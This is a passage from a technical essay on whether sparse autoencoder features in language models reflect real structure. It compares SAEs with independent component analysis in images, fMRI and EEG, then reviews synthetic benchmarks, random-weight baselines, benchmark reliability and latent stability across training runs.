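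The guarantee no longer holds if the mixing can be nonlinear. For any two continuous signals $x_1$ and $x_2$, let $u_1$ be the probability that the first signal is at most $x_1$, and let $u_2$ be the probability that the second is at most $x_2$, given the value of the first. Both are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and $u_2$ has the same distribution whatever $u_1$ is, so they are independent. But if $x_1$ was an equal mixture of two sources, $u_1$ is the same mixture on a different scale, so the sources have not been separated. Swapping the roles of the two signals gives another independent pair that also fails to separate the sources.

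Side information can restore uniqueness. Suppose two Gaussian sources have variances 4 and 1 in the first half of a recording, and 1 and 4 in the second half. Either half alone leaves infinitely many solutions, but only one pair of linear outputs, up to order and scale, is uncorrelated in both halves. Nonlinear methods use the same idea with an additional observed variable, such as the time or the experimental condition, and require the outputs to be independent at each of its values. They work only if that variable changes the sources in enough different ways.

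An SAE has a linear decoder, so it is closer to the linear case. The nonlinear result matters for attempts to repair SAEs with a more flexible decoder. Such a decoder could fit the circles and spirals on which some concepts lie, but it could also rearrange the true features in ways the data would not rule out.

### How little the edge filters gained

ICA makes its linear outputs as independent as possible, but they may still be far from independent. Bell and Sejnowski warned that an exact ICA solution may not exist. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how well the edge filters describe natural images. They used the dataset on which earlier work had reported ICA's largest advantage over PCA, which was more than 100% for colour images.

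Their comparison starts from the fact that decorrelating the pixels leaves a free choice of rotation, as in the example of the square. ICA chooses the rotation that makes the outputs most independent. The baseline was a rotation drawn at random, whose filters have no regular structure. The measure was multi-information, the total dependence between the outputs:

$$I(u) = \sum_i H(u_i) - H(u)$$

Here $H(u_i)$ is the entropy of one output and $H(u)$ is the joint entropy of all the outputs. Most of the reduction in dependence came from decorrelation, which the random rotation also achieved. The choice of edge filters accounted for only 3.20% of the total reduction in colour images and 2.39% in grey ones. Eichhorn and colleagues used patches of 7 by 7 pixels, but the advantage stayed at about 3% in larger patches.

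They then fitted a model in which the probability of a decorrelated patch depends only on its overall contrast. Rotation does not affect this model, so the shape of the filters is irrelevant to it. The contrast model has only two parameters, whereas ICA fits more than 10,000 on the colour patches, but it described the images better than ICA did. On grey patches, the average log-loss (lower is better) was 1.94 bits per component with random filters, 1.85 with ICA and 1.65 with the contrast model.

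Eichhorn and colleagues also tested the independence assumption directly. They shuffled each ICA output separately across patches, which destroys any dependence between the outputs, and then converted the shuffled outputs into responses of the random filters. The distributions of these responses changed from sharply peaked to almost Gaussian. Shuffling would have changed nothing if the ICA outputs had already been independent.

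These results do not rule out every sparse description of images. The study's ICA had no more filters than dimensions, but *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) had already extended sparse coding to larger dictionaries. Eichhorn and colleagues expected that a model with a larger dictionary and added noise might fit at least as well as the contrast model. They accepted that natural images contain much structure beyond correlations, but concluded that linear oriented filters capture little of it.

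These results are a warning against treating repeatable, interpretable SAE features as proof that a network has a sparse linear basis. The edge filters were repeatable, easy to interpret and similar to cells in the brain, yet the model behind them was false for the data. ICA returns a complete set of components whether or not its model fits the data, just as an SAE returns a dictionary whether or not the network has a sparse linear basis.

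The best filters also depended on the purpose. ICA gave the most independent outputs, but PCA could store images with the same reconstruction error using up to one bit less per component. We would expect this if the right units depend on what the observer wants from them, but it is also compatible with images having true parts that neither method finds.

### Repeated runs in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal over time from many small volumes of the brain, called voxels. *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* describes a version of ICA that factors the data matrix $X$, which has one row per time point and one column per voxel, as $X = AS$. Each row of $S$ is a map of the brain, and the matching column of $A$ gives that map's strength over time. Researchers interpret many of the maps as networks of regions that work together.

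ICA can produce different maps from different random starts. *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation*, published in 2026, still lists noise and convergence to local optima among the method's problems. A common remedy is ICASSO, which runs ICA many times and clusters similar components across runs. A tight cluster indicates a component that the algorithm finds reliably. In *Electroconvulsive Therapy Response in Major Depressive Disorder*, for example, researchers ran the Infomax algorithm 20 times with 75 components, then three raters inspected the maps and their frequency spectra.

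ICASSO helps with unlucky starts, but it cannot determine how many components there should be. The depression study chose a relatively high number and noted that the resulting components matched known brain networks. *Aberrant Resting-State Functional Connectivity of the Dorsal Attention Network in Tinnitus* used 15, based on a statistical criterion called minimum description length. Its researchers identified the attention network by eye and confirmed the choice with a template. The two studies don't contradict each other, since their data and aims differed. But as the number of components rises, one large network tends to break up into several smaller ones, much as SAE latents split in larger dictionaries. Each of these decompositions can be stable across runs, so stability does not establish which one matches the brain's own divisions.

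Researchers have disagreed about what independent component analysis algorithms select for. Daubechies and colleagues claimed that two popular ones, Infomax and FastICA, select for sparsity rather than independence, and supported this with experiments on artificial data. Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* that these experiments do not prove the claim and that the algorithms do identify maximally independent sources.

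Sparsity and independence are easy to confuse as goals because they often favour the same directions. Rotating decorrelated data leaves the joint entropy $H(u)$ unchanged, so ICA can reduce the dependence between outputs only by lowering their individual entropies. For a given variance, a Gaussian has the highest entropy, and a sparse distribution, with many values near zero and a few large ones, has less. If the true sources are sparse, looking for either property can therefore find the same directions.

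Maximizing sparsity and maximizing independence give different coordinates in the example of the square. The true sources are independent, but both are always active, at +1 or −1. After the 45-degree rotation, exactly one coordinate is active at a time, and the sum of absolute values falls from 2 to $\sqrt 2$. A method that rewards sparsity would choose the rotated, dependent coordinates, and repeated runs would give the same result. The absorbed dictionary of the previous section is a similar case.

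### A check from outside the objective

In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp record voltages from the brain, eyes and muscles. The true sources are unknown here too, but physics can be used to test ICA components. If a small patch of cortex is active in synchrony, its voltages on the scalp should look like those of a single current dipole, a tiny battery at one place in the head. Each ICA component has a scalp map, which lists how strongly it contributes to each electrode. Researchers can fit a dipole to this map and measure how much of the map the dipole doesn't explain.

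Delorme, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar*, applied 22 algorithms to 13 recordings of 71 channels each, made during a memory task. For each algorithm, they measured how much mutual information it removed between channels and how many of its components were near-dipolar. The table shows eight of the algorithms and counts a component as near-dipolar if a dipole leaves less than 10% of its map unexplained.

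| Algorithm | Mutual information removed (kbit/s) | Near-dipolar components |
|---|---|---|
| AMICA | 43.12 | 48.6% |
| Infomax | 43.07 | 41.6% |
| FastICA | 42.71 | 35.5% |
| SOBI | 42.51 | 24.5% |
| Sphering | 42.34 | 87.0% |
| PCA | 41.86 | 4.4% |
| SONS | 41.76 | 37.5% |
| ERICA | 38.78 | 39.7% |

Across 18 algorithms, the more independent the components were, the more of them looked like dipoles. With a stricter 5% limit for counting a component as dipole-like, a straight line accounted for 96% of the variation between algorithms. When the 13 recordings were analysed separately, the trend was positive in 12, although a line accounted for only 64% of the variation on average. None of the algorithms was given the electrode positions or any information about how currents spread through the head. If the components were merely artefacts of each algorithm's objective, there would be no obvious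 reason for their maps to have the right physical shape.

The 18 algorithms do not include sphering or the three that removed the least mutual information. Sphering is a simple decorrelation, and each of its maps peaks at one electrode. Such a map resembles that of a dipole directly beneath the electrode whether or not there is a source there, so a method can pass the dipole test without finding a source. The other three, among them SONS and ERICA, worked poorly on these data for reasons that Delorme and colleagues could not explain. Even so, 27 to 40% of their components were near-dipolar, which does not fit the trend. Delorme and colleagues also caution that a near-dipolar map does not rule out every other arrangement of sources. Even for AMICA, about half of the components failed the test.

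Still, this is much better evidence than the edge filters provide. AMICA removed only about 3% more mutual information than PCA, close to the margin by which the edge filters beat a random rotation, but it found eleven times as many near-dipolar components as PCA in the EEG data. The size of an improvement in the training objective is therefore a poor guide to whether the components are real.

Agreement between runs is necessary but is a weaker test than the dipole fit, because optimizing the same objective can produce the same wrong components every time. The dipole fit adds support because no algorithm was trained to achieve it.

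An outside criterion no longer counts as evidence for results that researchers used it to choose. *Neurophysiologic Characterization of Resting State Connectivity Abnormalities in Schizophrenia Patients* notes that people often take the link between independence and dipoles as evidence that ICA of EEG is physiologically valid. *Using Multiple Decomposition Methods and Cluster Analysis* selects components by dipole fit. This is a reasonable way to remove implausible components, but the good fit of the remaining ones is then not further evidence of validity. The same would apply to SAE latents chosen for their clear descriptions.

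### Where the analogy with language models is weak

EEG is an unusually favourable case because the mixing is linear. Voltages from different sources add up almost instantly at each electrode. No comparable law guarantees that a language model's activation is a sum of features.

ICA of EEG separates at most 71 sources from 71 channels, so a single matrix can undo the mixing. But an SAE usually has far more features than there are dimensions, so no matrix can recover them all. Comon's theorem in its basic form therefore does not apply to SAEs, and the uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries are more relevant. Independence is also a doubtful assumption for features that tend to occur together, such as algebra and mathematics.

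Nobody knows what shape a true feature of a language model should have, so there is no direct equivalent of the dipole. But researchers can examine a network more fully than a brain. They can record its activations without measurement noise, read its weights and run it on as many inputs as they like. They can also change a single latent and measure how the output responds. A standard SAE is not trained to predict that response, so the response could serve as an outside criterion for judging the latent.

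## Tests on data with known features and on networks with none

In EEG, physics provided a check on the components that was independent of the algorithms. For SAEs, researchers can create a check by controlling what there is to find. They can build artificial activations from a sparse linear basis, so that any failure to recover the features is due to the method. They can also try to remove what a score is supposed to measure by replacing a network's weights or part of a dictionary with random numbers. If this removes all of it, a high score is an artefact.

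### Sparse features that SAEs miss

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each artificial activation. These features occurred independently, with strengths close to 1. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its settings matched the data. The activations also had only one sparse decomposition, because random directions in 100 dimensions almost certainly satisfy the spark condition for up to 50 active features, and practically no activation contained more.

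In the easier version of the test, every feature was active on 0.625% of samples. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on each input, recovered 99.9% of the features. Three other designs recovered almost none:

- BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.
- Matryoshka trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

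With BatchTopK, for example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder vector. Yet all three designs explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would consider a reasonable fit.

TopK's success shows that gradient descent can find these features, so the other three designs fail because of how they work or how they were trained. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that strictly limiting the number of active features for every input leaves training less room to find alternative representations. The limit doesn't have to match the true number of active features, which mostly varied between 11 and 29 while TopK always used 20.

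The wrong directions can explain two thirds of the variance because there are so many to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, the closest one to any given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the part of the vector along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Repeating this 20 times, each time on the remainder, would leave only about $0.88^{20} \approx 8\%$. A random dictionary with a good search procedure could therefore explain more than 90% of the variance without containing any true features.

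The more realistic version of the test gave the features very unequal frequencies, from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 316,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Yet all four designs explained 71% of the variance. Explained variance is a poor measure of recovery here because rare features contribute so little to it. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%, so an SAE could miss the remaining 57% with hardly any effect on its reconstruction error.

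### Correlation and hierarchy

Features in a real network probably don't occur independently, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger artificial model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. For each activation, their program draws correlated random numbers, one per feature. It switches a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold, which sets how often the feature occurs. The program then arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time. "Dog", for example, would require "animal" and exclude "bird". Finally, the program gives each active feature a strength and adds up the features' directions, scaled by those strengths. About 34 features are active on average. The model also includes superposition, since the average feature has a cosine of about 0.15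 with its closest neighbour.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each. They deliberately used fewer latents than features, because they believe this is always the case for language models. No design recovered the features perfectly. They also tested each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best, using the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the latent's firings are correct) and recall (how many of the feature's occurrences it detects). The best design, Matryoshka, scored about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the same activations scored 0.974. SAEs can therefore detect features less accurately than probes even when every feature is a direction.

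The benchmark reproduced several other observations from language models. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost equally well.

The ranking of designs is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark and found that Matryoshka recovered the features worst and TopK best. With 100 latents active, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest decoder vector was 0.375 for Matryoshka, 0.489 for BatchTopK and 0.825 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but they ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK. The two groups measured recovery slightly differently and used different training settings. This reversal shows why it is risky to conclude from a single artificial test that one design is better than another.

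### Feature hedging

When a dictionary has too few latents, training can mix correlated features in one latent, which is called feature hedging. Suppose a rare feature has direction $a$, and a second feature, with direction $b$, occurs half of the time that the first does and never without it. Both have strength 1, their directions are perpendicular, and the dictionary has only one latent for them.

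If the latent's decoder vector is $a$, the latent reconstructs the first feature perfectly but never the second. The squared error, averaged over the inputs where the first feature is present, is 0.5. The direction with the lowest error is about $0.85a + 0.53b$, which reduces the error to 0.19. Training therefore favours a latent that matches neither feature, and more data would not change this.

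The reconstruction term of the loss causes hedging, while the pressure for sparsity causes absorption. A larger dictionary could end the hedging in this example by giving the second feature its own latent. But the L1 penalty would then favour absorption, so absorption might just replace the hedging.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that stronger correlations between features raised the explained variance and slightly lowered the F1 score, as expected from hedging. Their benchmark may make some failure inevitable, because a dictionary with 4,096 latents cannot represent 16,384 features, but they argue that an SAE should still cleanly recover the features it has room for. A shortage of latents also cannot explain the results of the test with 3,200 features, where three of the four designs failed even though the dictionaries were large enough.

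### Why a better search can give worse features

One of the five designs, the Matching Pursuit SAE, has no separate encoder. It picks the decoder vector most closely aligned with the activation, subtracts the part of the activation along that direction, and repeats this on the remainder. This should reduce the amortisation gap. It gave the best reconstructions on SynthSAEBench, but its latents matched the features poorly.

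To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features fixed and reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which increased the overlap between features. As the overlap grew, Matching Pursuit explained more variance, even though its decoder vectors and its detection of features got worse. The other designs explained less variance.

The earlier calculation with random directions suggests how this can happen. With 4,096 random directions and 25 steps, a search of this kind would explain roughly 18% of the variance in 1,536 dimensions but 70% in 256. A wrong direction happens to fit the unexplained part of the activation more often when there are more directions per dimension. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting. The accidental matches are just as useful on new samples, so it differs from memorising the training data.

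In Nelson and colleagues' experiment on Pythia, a multi-step encoder gave the best reconstruction and the least stable latents. This is only weak evidence that Pythia's activations have no sparse basis if a more powerful encoder can improve reconstruction while making the latents worse even when such a basis exists.

### Dictionaries with random parts

On real activations, nobody can count the recovered features. Researchers rely on indirect tests instead, many of them collected in a suite called SAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether such tests can distinguish a trained SAE from one that is partly random. Besides explained variance, they used three tests:

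- For interpretability, a language model has to predict from a latent's description which passages activate it.
- For sparse probing, a classifier has to detect a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from the values of one or a few latents.
- For causal editing, a test called RAVEL changes latents to alter one fact without altering others. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

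They then trained SAEs under three restrictions. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions. A nearly frozen decoder can change, but each vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. The table gives results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160.

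| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing score comes from the baseline with a frozen decoder and the editing score from the one with a nearly frozen decoder, and no single baseline matches trained SAEs on all three measures. They also compared averages over three runs for two designs, in two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons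 of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing. Training therefore usually helps, but by less than we would expect if high scores required the network's true features.

The restricted dictionaries are also only partly random. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, and when the encoder is frozen, the decoder can still learn what to add to the reconstruction. The directions in the table's frozen decoder also came from a distribution fitted to the covariance of real activations.

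The nearly frozen decoder has even more freedom. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that its reach includes any given feature direction exactly is below $10^{-315}$, but a partial match is easy. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction $r$ is almost perpendicular to any feature direction $f$. The vector $0.8r + 0.6f$ satisfies the restriction and has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature, while two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Even when Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine with the starting direction to 0.95, a decoder vector could have a cosine of about 0.31 with a chosen feature. Such partial matches may partly explain why the editing score then fell only from 0.728 to 0.681.

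### Which benchmark scores are reliable

A more direct control is to randomise the whole dictionary. As part of an audit of six SAEBench tests, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, compared a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B with two degraded versions. In one, he shuffled the decoder vectors, so each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The other had random weights and a threshold that kept L0 the same.

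| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing on more datasets (sae-probes) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

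Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or interpretability, because these tests depend only on when latents fire and don't measure whether their directions are right. This helps to explain why a frozen decoder did so well on probing in the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues. The random weights did worse on every test, although a reader who didn't know the source of their probing score, 0.744, might take it for a weak but meaningful result.

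The editing score fell to about 0.29 for both degraded versions, while the partly trained baselines in the previous table scored between 0.55 and 0.73. The dictionaries differed in size and training, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the large difference suggests that the partly trained ones had learned something useful for editing.

The last two tests in the table failed other checks. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are men. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most important for recognising one profession and checks whether this also impairs recognition of other professions.

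Chanin tested spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation on SynthSAEBench, where he could include a perfect oracle. Its decoder vectors are the true directions of the 4,096 most frequent features, and its latents have exactly the right values. The oracle scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. When 500 latents were removed on the first test instead of the usual ten, SAEs with better directions tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Targeted probe perturbation scores at the usual setting had almost no correlation with the quality of the directions. With 500 latents removed, both scores also fell as SAEs were trained longer on Gemma.

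Chanin recommends against using either test. He recommends reconstruction measures, both forms of sparse probing, interpretability and the main RAVEL score, but they have passed different checks. Sparse probing agreed fairly well with the true directions on artificial data, with rank correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Interpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real model, so he could check only that their scores were repeatable and rose with training. Reconstruction measures are the least noisy, but with Matching Pursuit they can improve while the latents get worse.

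Even the recommended tests are poor at detecting small improvements. Sparse probing with 16 latents on artificial data gave almost every SAE an accuracy above 0.99 for features the dictionary had room to represent, although the SAEs' average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. In another experiment, Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Of the other three, sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable.

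Noise also limits what we can conclude from the near ties between trained and frozen dictionaries. For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, Chanin estimates that two single evaluations must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.72 and 0.69. Averaging over three runs improves the comparison, but a tie on a noisy test is not good evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

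### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead of the dictionary. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. In some versions, they redrew every weight from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In others, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomised the rest. They also used the models as they were before training.

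To score a latent's description, a language model read passages with some words marked and judged whether the marks were in the right places for that latent. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model, but the random versions scored clearly lower on the smallest. Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found clear differences between trained and random networks, one on single-layer transformers and the other on models trained on chess games.

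In a stricter control, every occurrence of a token received a new random vector. The word "dog" then had a different vector each time it appeared, so an SAE had nothing consistent to find. The interpretability scores fell to about chance.

The comparison with this control suggests why random networks score so well. In most of them, "dog" also has a random vector, but it is always the same one. Suppose the inputs to a layer are sparse sums $h = As$, and the layer multiplies them by a random matrix $W$. The result is

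$$Wh = (WA)\,s$$

so the strengths $s$ are unchanged, and only the feature directions are different. A real layer also contains nonlinear steps, but in small simulations by Heap and colleagues, random networks with such steps seemed to preserve sparse structure and perhaps even to strengthen it. They leave open which of the two explains the results for transformers.

A random transformer may therefore have something close to a sparse linear basis, inherited from the words in its input. Korznikov and colleagues cite the study as evidence that SAEs find spurious features in networks without learned structure, but a latent that correctly detects the word "dog" represents a real property of the input, even though the network didn't learn to compute it.

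Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks that did not show up in the interpretability scores. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in the trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. Spread is only a rough measure of abstractness, since it would also be high for a latent that fired on unrelated words at random, and it was consistently high in the noise control.

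The paper first appeared under the title "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". In the later version, Heap and colleagues state that they do not claim SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones. Their result means that a high average interpretability score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned features. Researchers could make the same comparison for other properties, such as seed stability in a trained and a random GPT-2.

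### A sparse basis would not prevent the failures

SAEs miss features, mix them together and perform worse than linear probes even on data constructed to have a sparse linear basis. We should therefore expect these failures on language models whether or not the models have such a basis, so the failures alone don't show that language models lack one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is in the architectures and their training, not in the linear representation hypothesis. This does not follow for real networks. The methods could be faulty and the networks' activations could also lack a sparse basis, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. Tests on artificial data cannot rule this out, because the data were built to have the structure that is in dispute.

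SynthSAEBench reproduces many of the failures seen in language models, but that isn't strong evidence for a sparse basis either, because data with curved or dense features might reproduce them too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest building artificial models based on different hypotheses, including concept manifolds, and comparing how SAEs train on each of them and on language models. That could distinguish between the first two explanations if the hypotheses predicted different results.

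The artificial data are even less informative about the other two explanations, because the experimenter chose in advance what counts as a feature and there are no network weights to decompose instead.

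## Whether retraining returns the same features

Another way to test an SAE on a real network is to retrain the SAE from a different random start and check whether it learns the same latents. As with independent component analysis, agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient, and different kinds of disagreement mean different things.

### Matching latents across runs

The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers must match the latents from two runs before comparing them. They usually do this by the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors. Nearest matching pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other run, so several latents can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each latent at most once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity.

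Nearest matching and one-to-one matching can disagree when latents split. If one run has a single latent for mathematics and the other has two very similar ones, nearest matching finds a partner for both of them, while one-to-one matching finds a partner for only one. In practice, this rarely matters. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found almost the same share of matched latents with both methods. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

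Most studies count two latents as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7. Such a match almost never occurs by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.14. But a cosine of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so two latents counted as the same may differ considerably.

Some researchers report the share of latents whose cosine is above a threshold, and others report the average cosine. With a threshold of 0.7, both measures give 0.8 if 80% of the pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the rest have 0.2. But if every pair has a cosine of 0.69, the share is zero and the average is 0.69. The result also depends on whether researchers compare decoder vectors, which are what latents add to the reconstruction, or encoder vectors, which help determine when latents fire. Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter than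 most because it requires the encoder and decoder vectors to both pick the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7.

### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. With dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on a block of neurons in Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents in one run had a match in the other run. With dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% did. When they compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents had no match in any of the other eight. This unmatched share fell slowly as they added runs, and the trend suggested that it would never reach zero.

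Some of the latents without partners were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss properties that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a universal list of the features a network uses.

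Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, arguing that researchers can achieve high consistency with the right design and training. They report an average cosine of 0.82 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B, using one-to-one matching.

Averaging explains only part of the difference. In Song and colleagues' experiment on Pythia, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above about 0.58, so the share of similar latents was high too. But their dictionaries had half as many latents, they used a different part of the network, and they compared only decoder vectors. They also tried several settings for each design and reported the one with the most consistent dictionaries. For TopK on Pythia, that setting was 20 active latents, the fewest they tried. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap falls when more latents are active.

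Two runs can also learn similar directions but activate different latents on the same input. Nelson and colleagues' TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M were almost as similar across runs as Song and colleagues', yet only about 40% of the latents active in either run on a given input were active in both. These dictionaries may be consistent enough for reusing a list of directions, but not for explaining what happened on one input.

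### Ninety-six runs on one layer

If a latent from one run has no match in another, two runs aren't enough to tell whether it rarely appears or is missing from the second run by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent in one run, they measured its reappearance rate, the share of the other 95 runs that contained a match. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

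About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, and the average reappearance rate was about 75%. Elsewhere, the paper reports shares of 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size, so the exact shares are less certain than the general pattern. An SAE therefore finds a large group of the same latents in almost every run and a smaller group that is nearly unique to each run.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

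These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's, even with the same model and dictionary size. On layer 7 of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found 57% of latents in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. Their method differed from Paulo and Belrose's in two ways, whose effects nobody has separated: they decomposed the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, instead of the output of one block of neurons, and they did not require encoder vectors to match.

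The stable and unstable latents in GPT-2 also responded to different things. Typical descriptions of unstable latents were "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and "words ending in the substring '-el'", while stable latents had descriptions such as "reflexive pronouns" and "words related to peace and calmness". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy on 100 examples.

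To test how much stable and unstable latents contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues set some of each to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They also fed the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44%), they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Four unstable latents together fire more often than one stable latent, about 0.72 times per 100 tokens against 0.44, but removing unstable latents at this ratio did much less damage on both measures. Both measures are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable latent could still matter a great deal on the few inputs where it fires.

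### Trained and random networks

Heap and colleagues showed that descriptions of latents can score well even when the network has random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their own experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights to see whether stability is a better test. Most stable latents disappeared and unstable ones dominated over a wide range of matching thresholds, although the descriptions could still score highly. Stability was therefore the better test, and the stable core in the trained GPT-2 depends on something the network learned.

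It is less clear why the random network's latents were unstable. If a random network preserves sparse structure from its word embeddings, as Heap and colleagues suggest, an SAE should be able to find a latent for each common token in every run. The dictionary may have too few latents. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, three times the number of latents, so different runs might represent different tokens. In that case, the unstable latents would describe real properties of the input, and runs would differ only in which properties received a latent.

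### Do unstable latents share a subspace?

When two runs return different features, the features may be unrelated directions, or the runs may have divided the same region of activation space differently, as can happen with the three colours in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the second explanation applies to many unstable latents. They estimated that the decoder vectors of unstable latents effectively occupied 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large samples of stable latents. The main directions of the unstable latents' subspace in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors in one run worked almost as well on another.

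The unstable latents from different runs therefore lie in the same broad region rather than being scattered at random. That region is large, since 59 to 65% of 768 is about 450 to 500 dimensions. The result is much weaker than finding that particular latents always rotate within the same plane, as they might if each group represented one circle or curve. It also does not establish whether the region has directions of its own.

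To test whether a shared subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, all with strength 1. The latents for the 80 ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true directions. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the subspaces they spanned were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

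This shows that confining features to a small subspace is enough to make their latents unstable. But rotation within the plane probably explains only part of the instability. If 20 latents were spread around the plane, almost any direction in it would fall within the 45-degree matching threshold of one of them. A reappearance rate of 25% suggests that many of the learned latents pointed partly out of the plane, or that few of them represented the plane at all.

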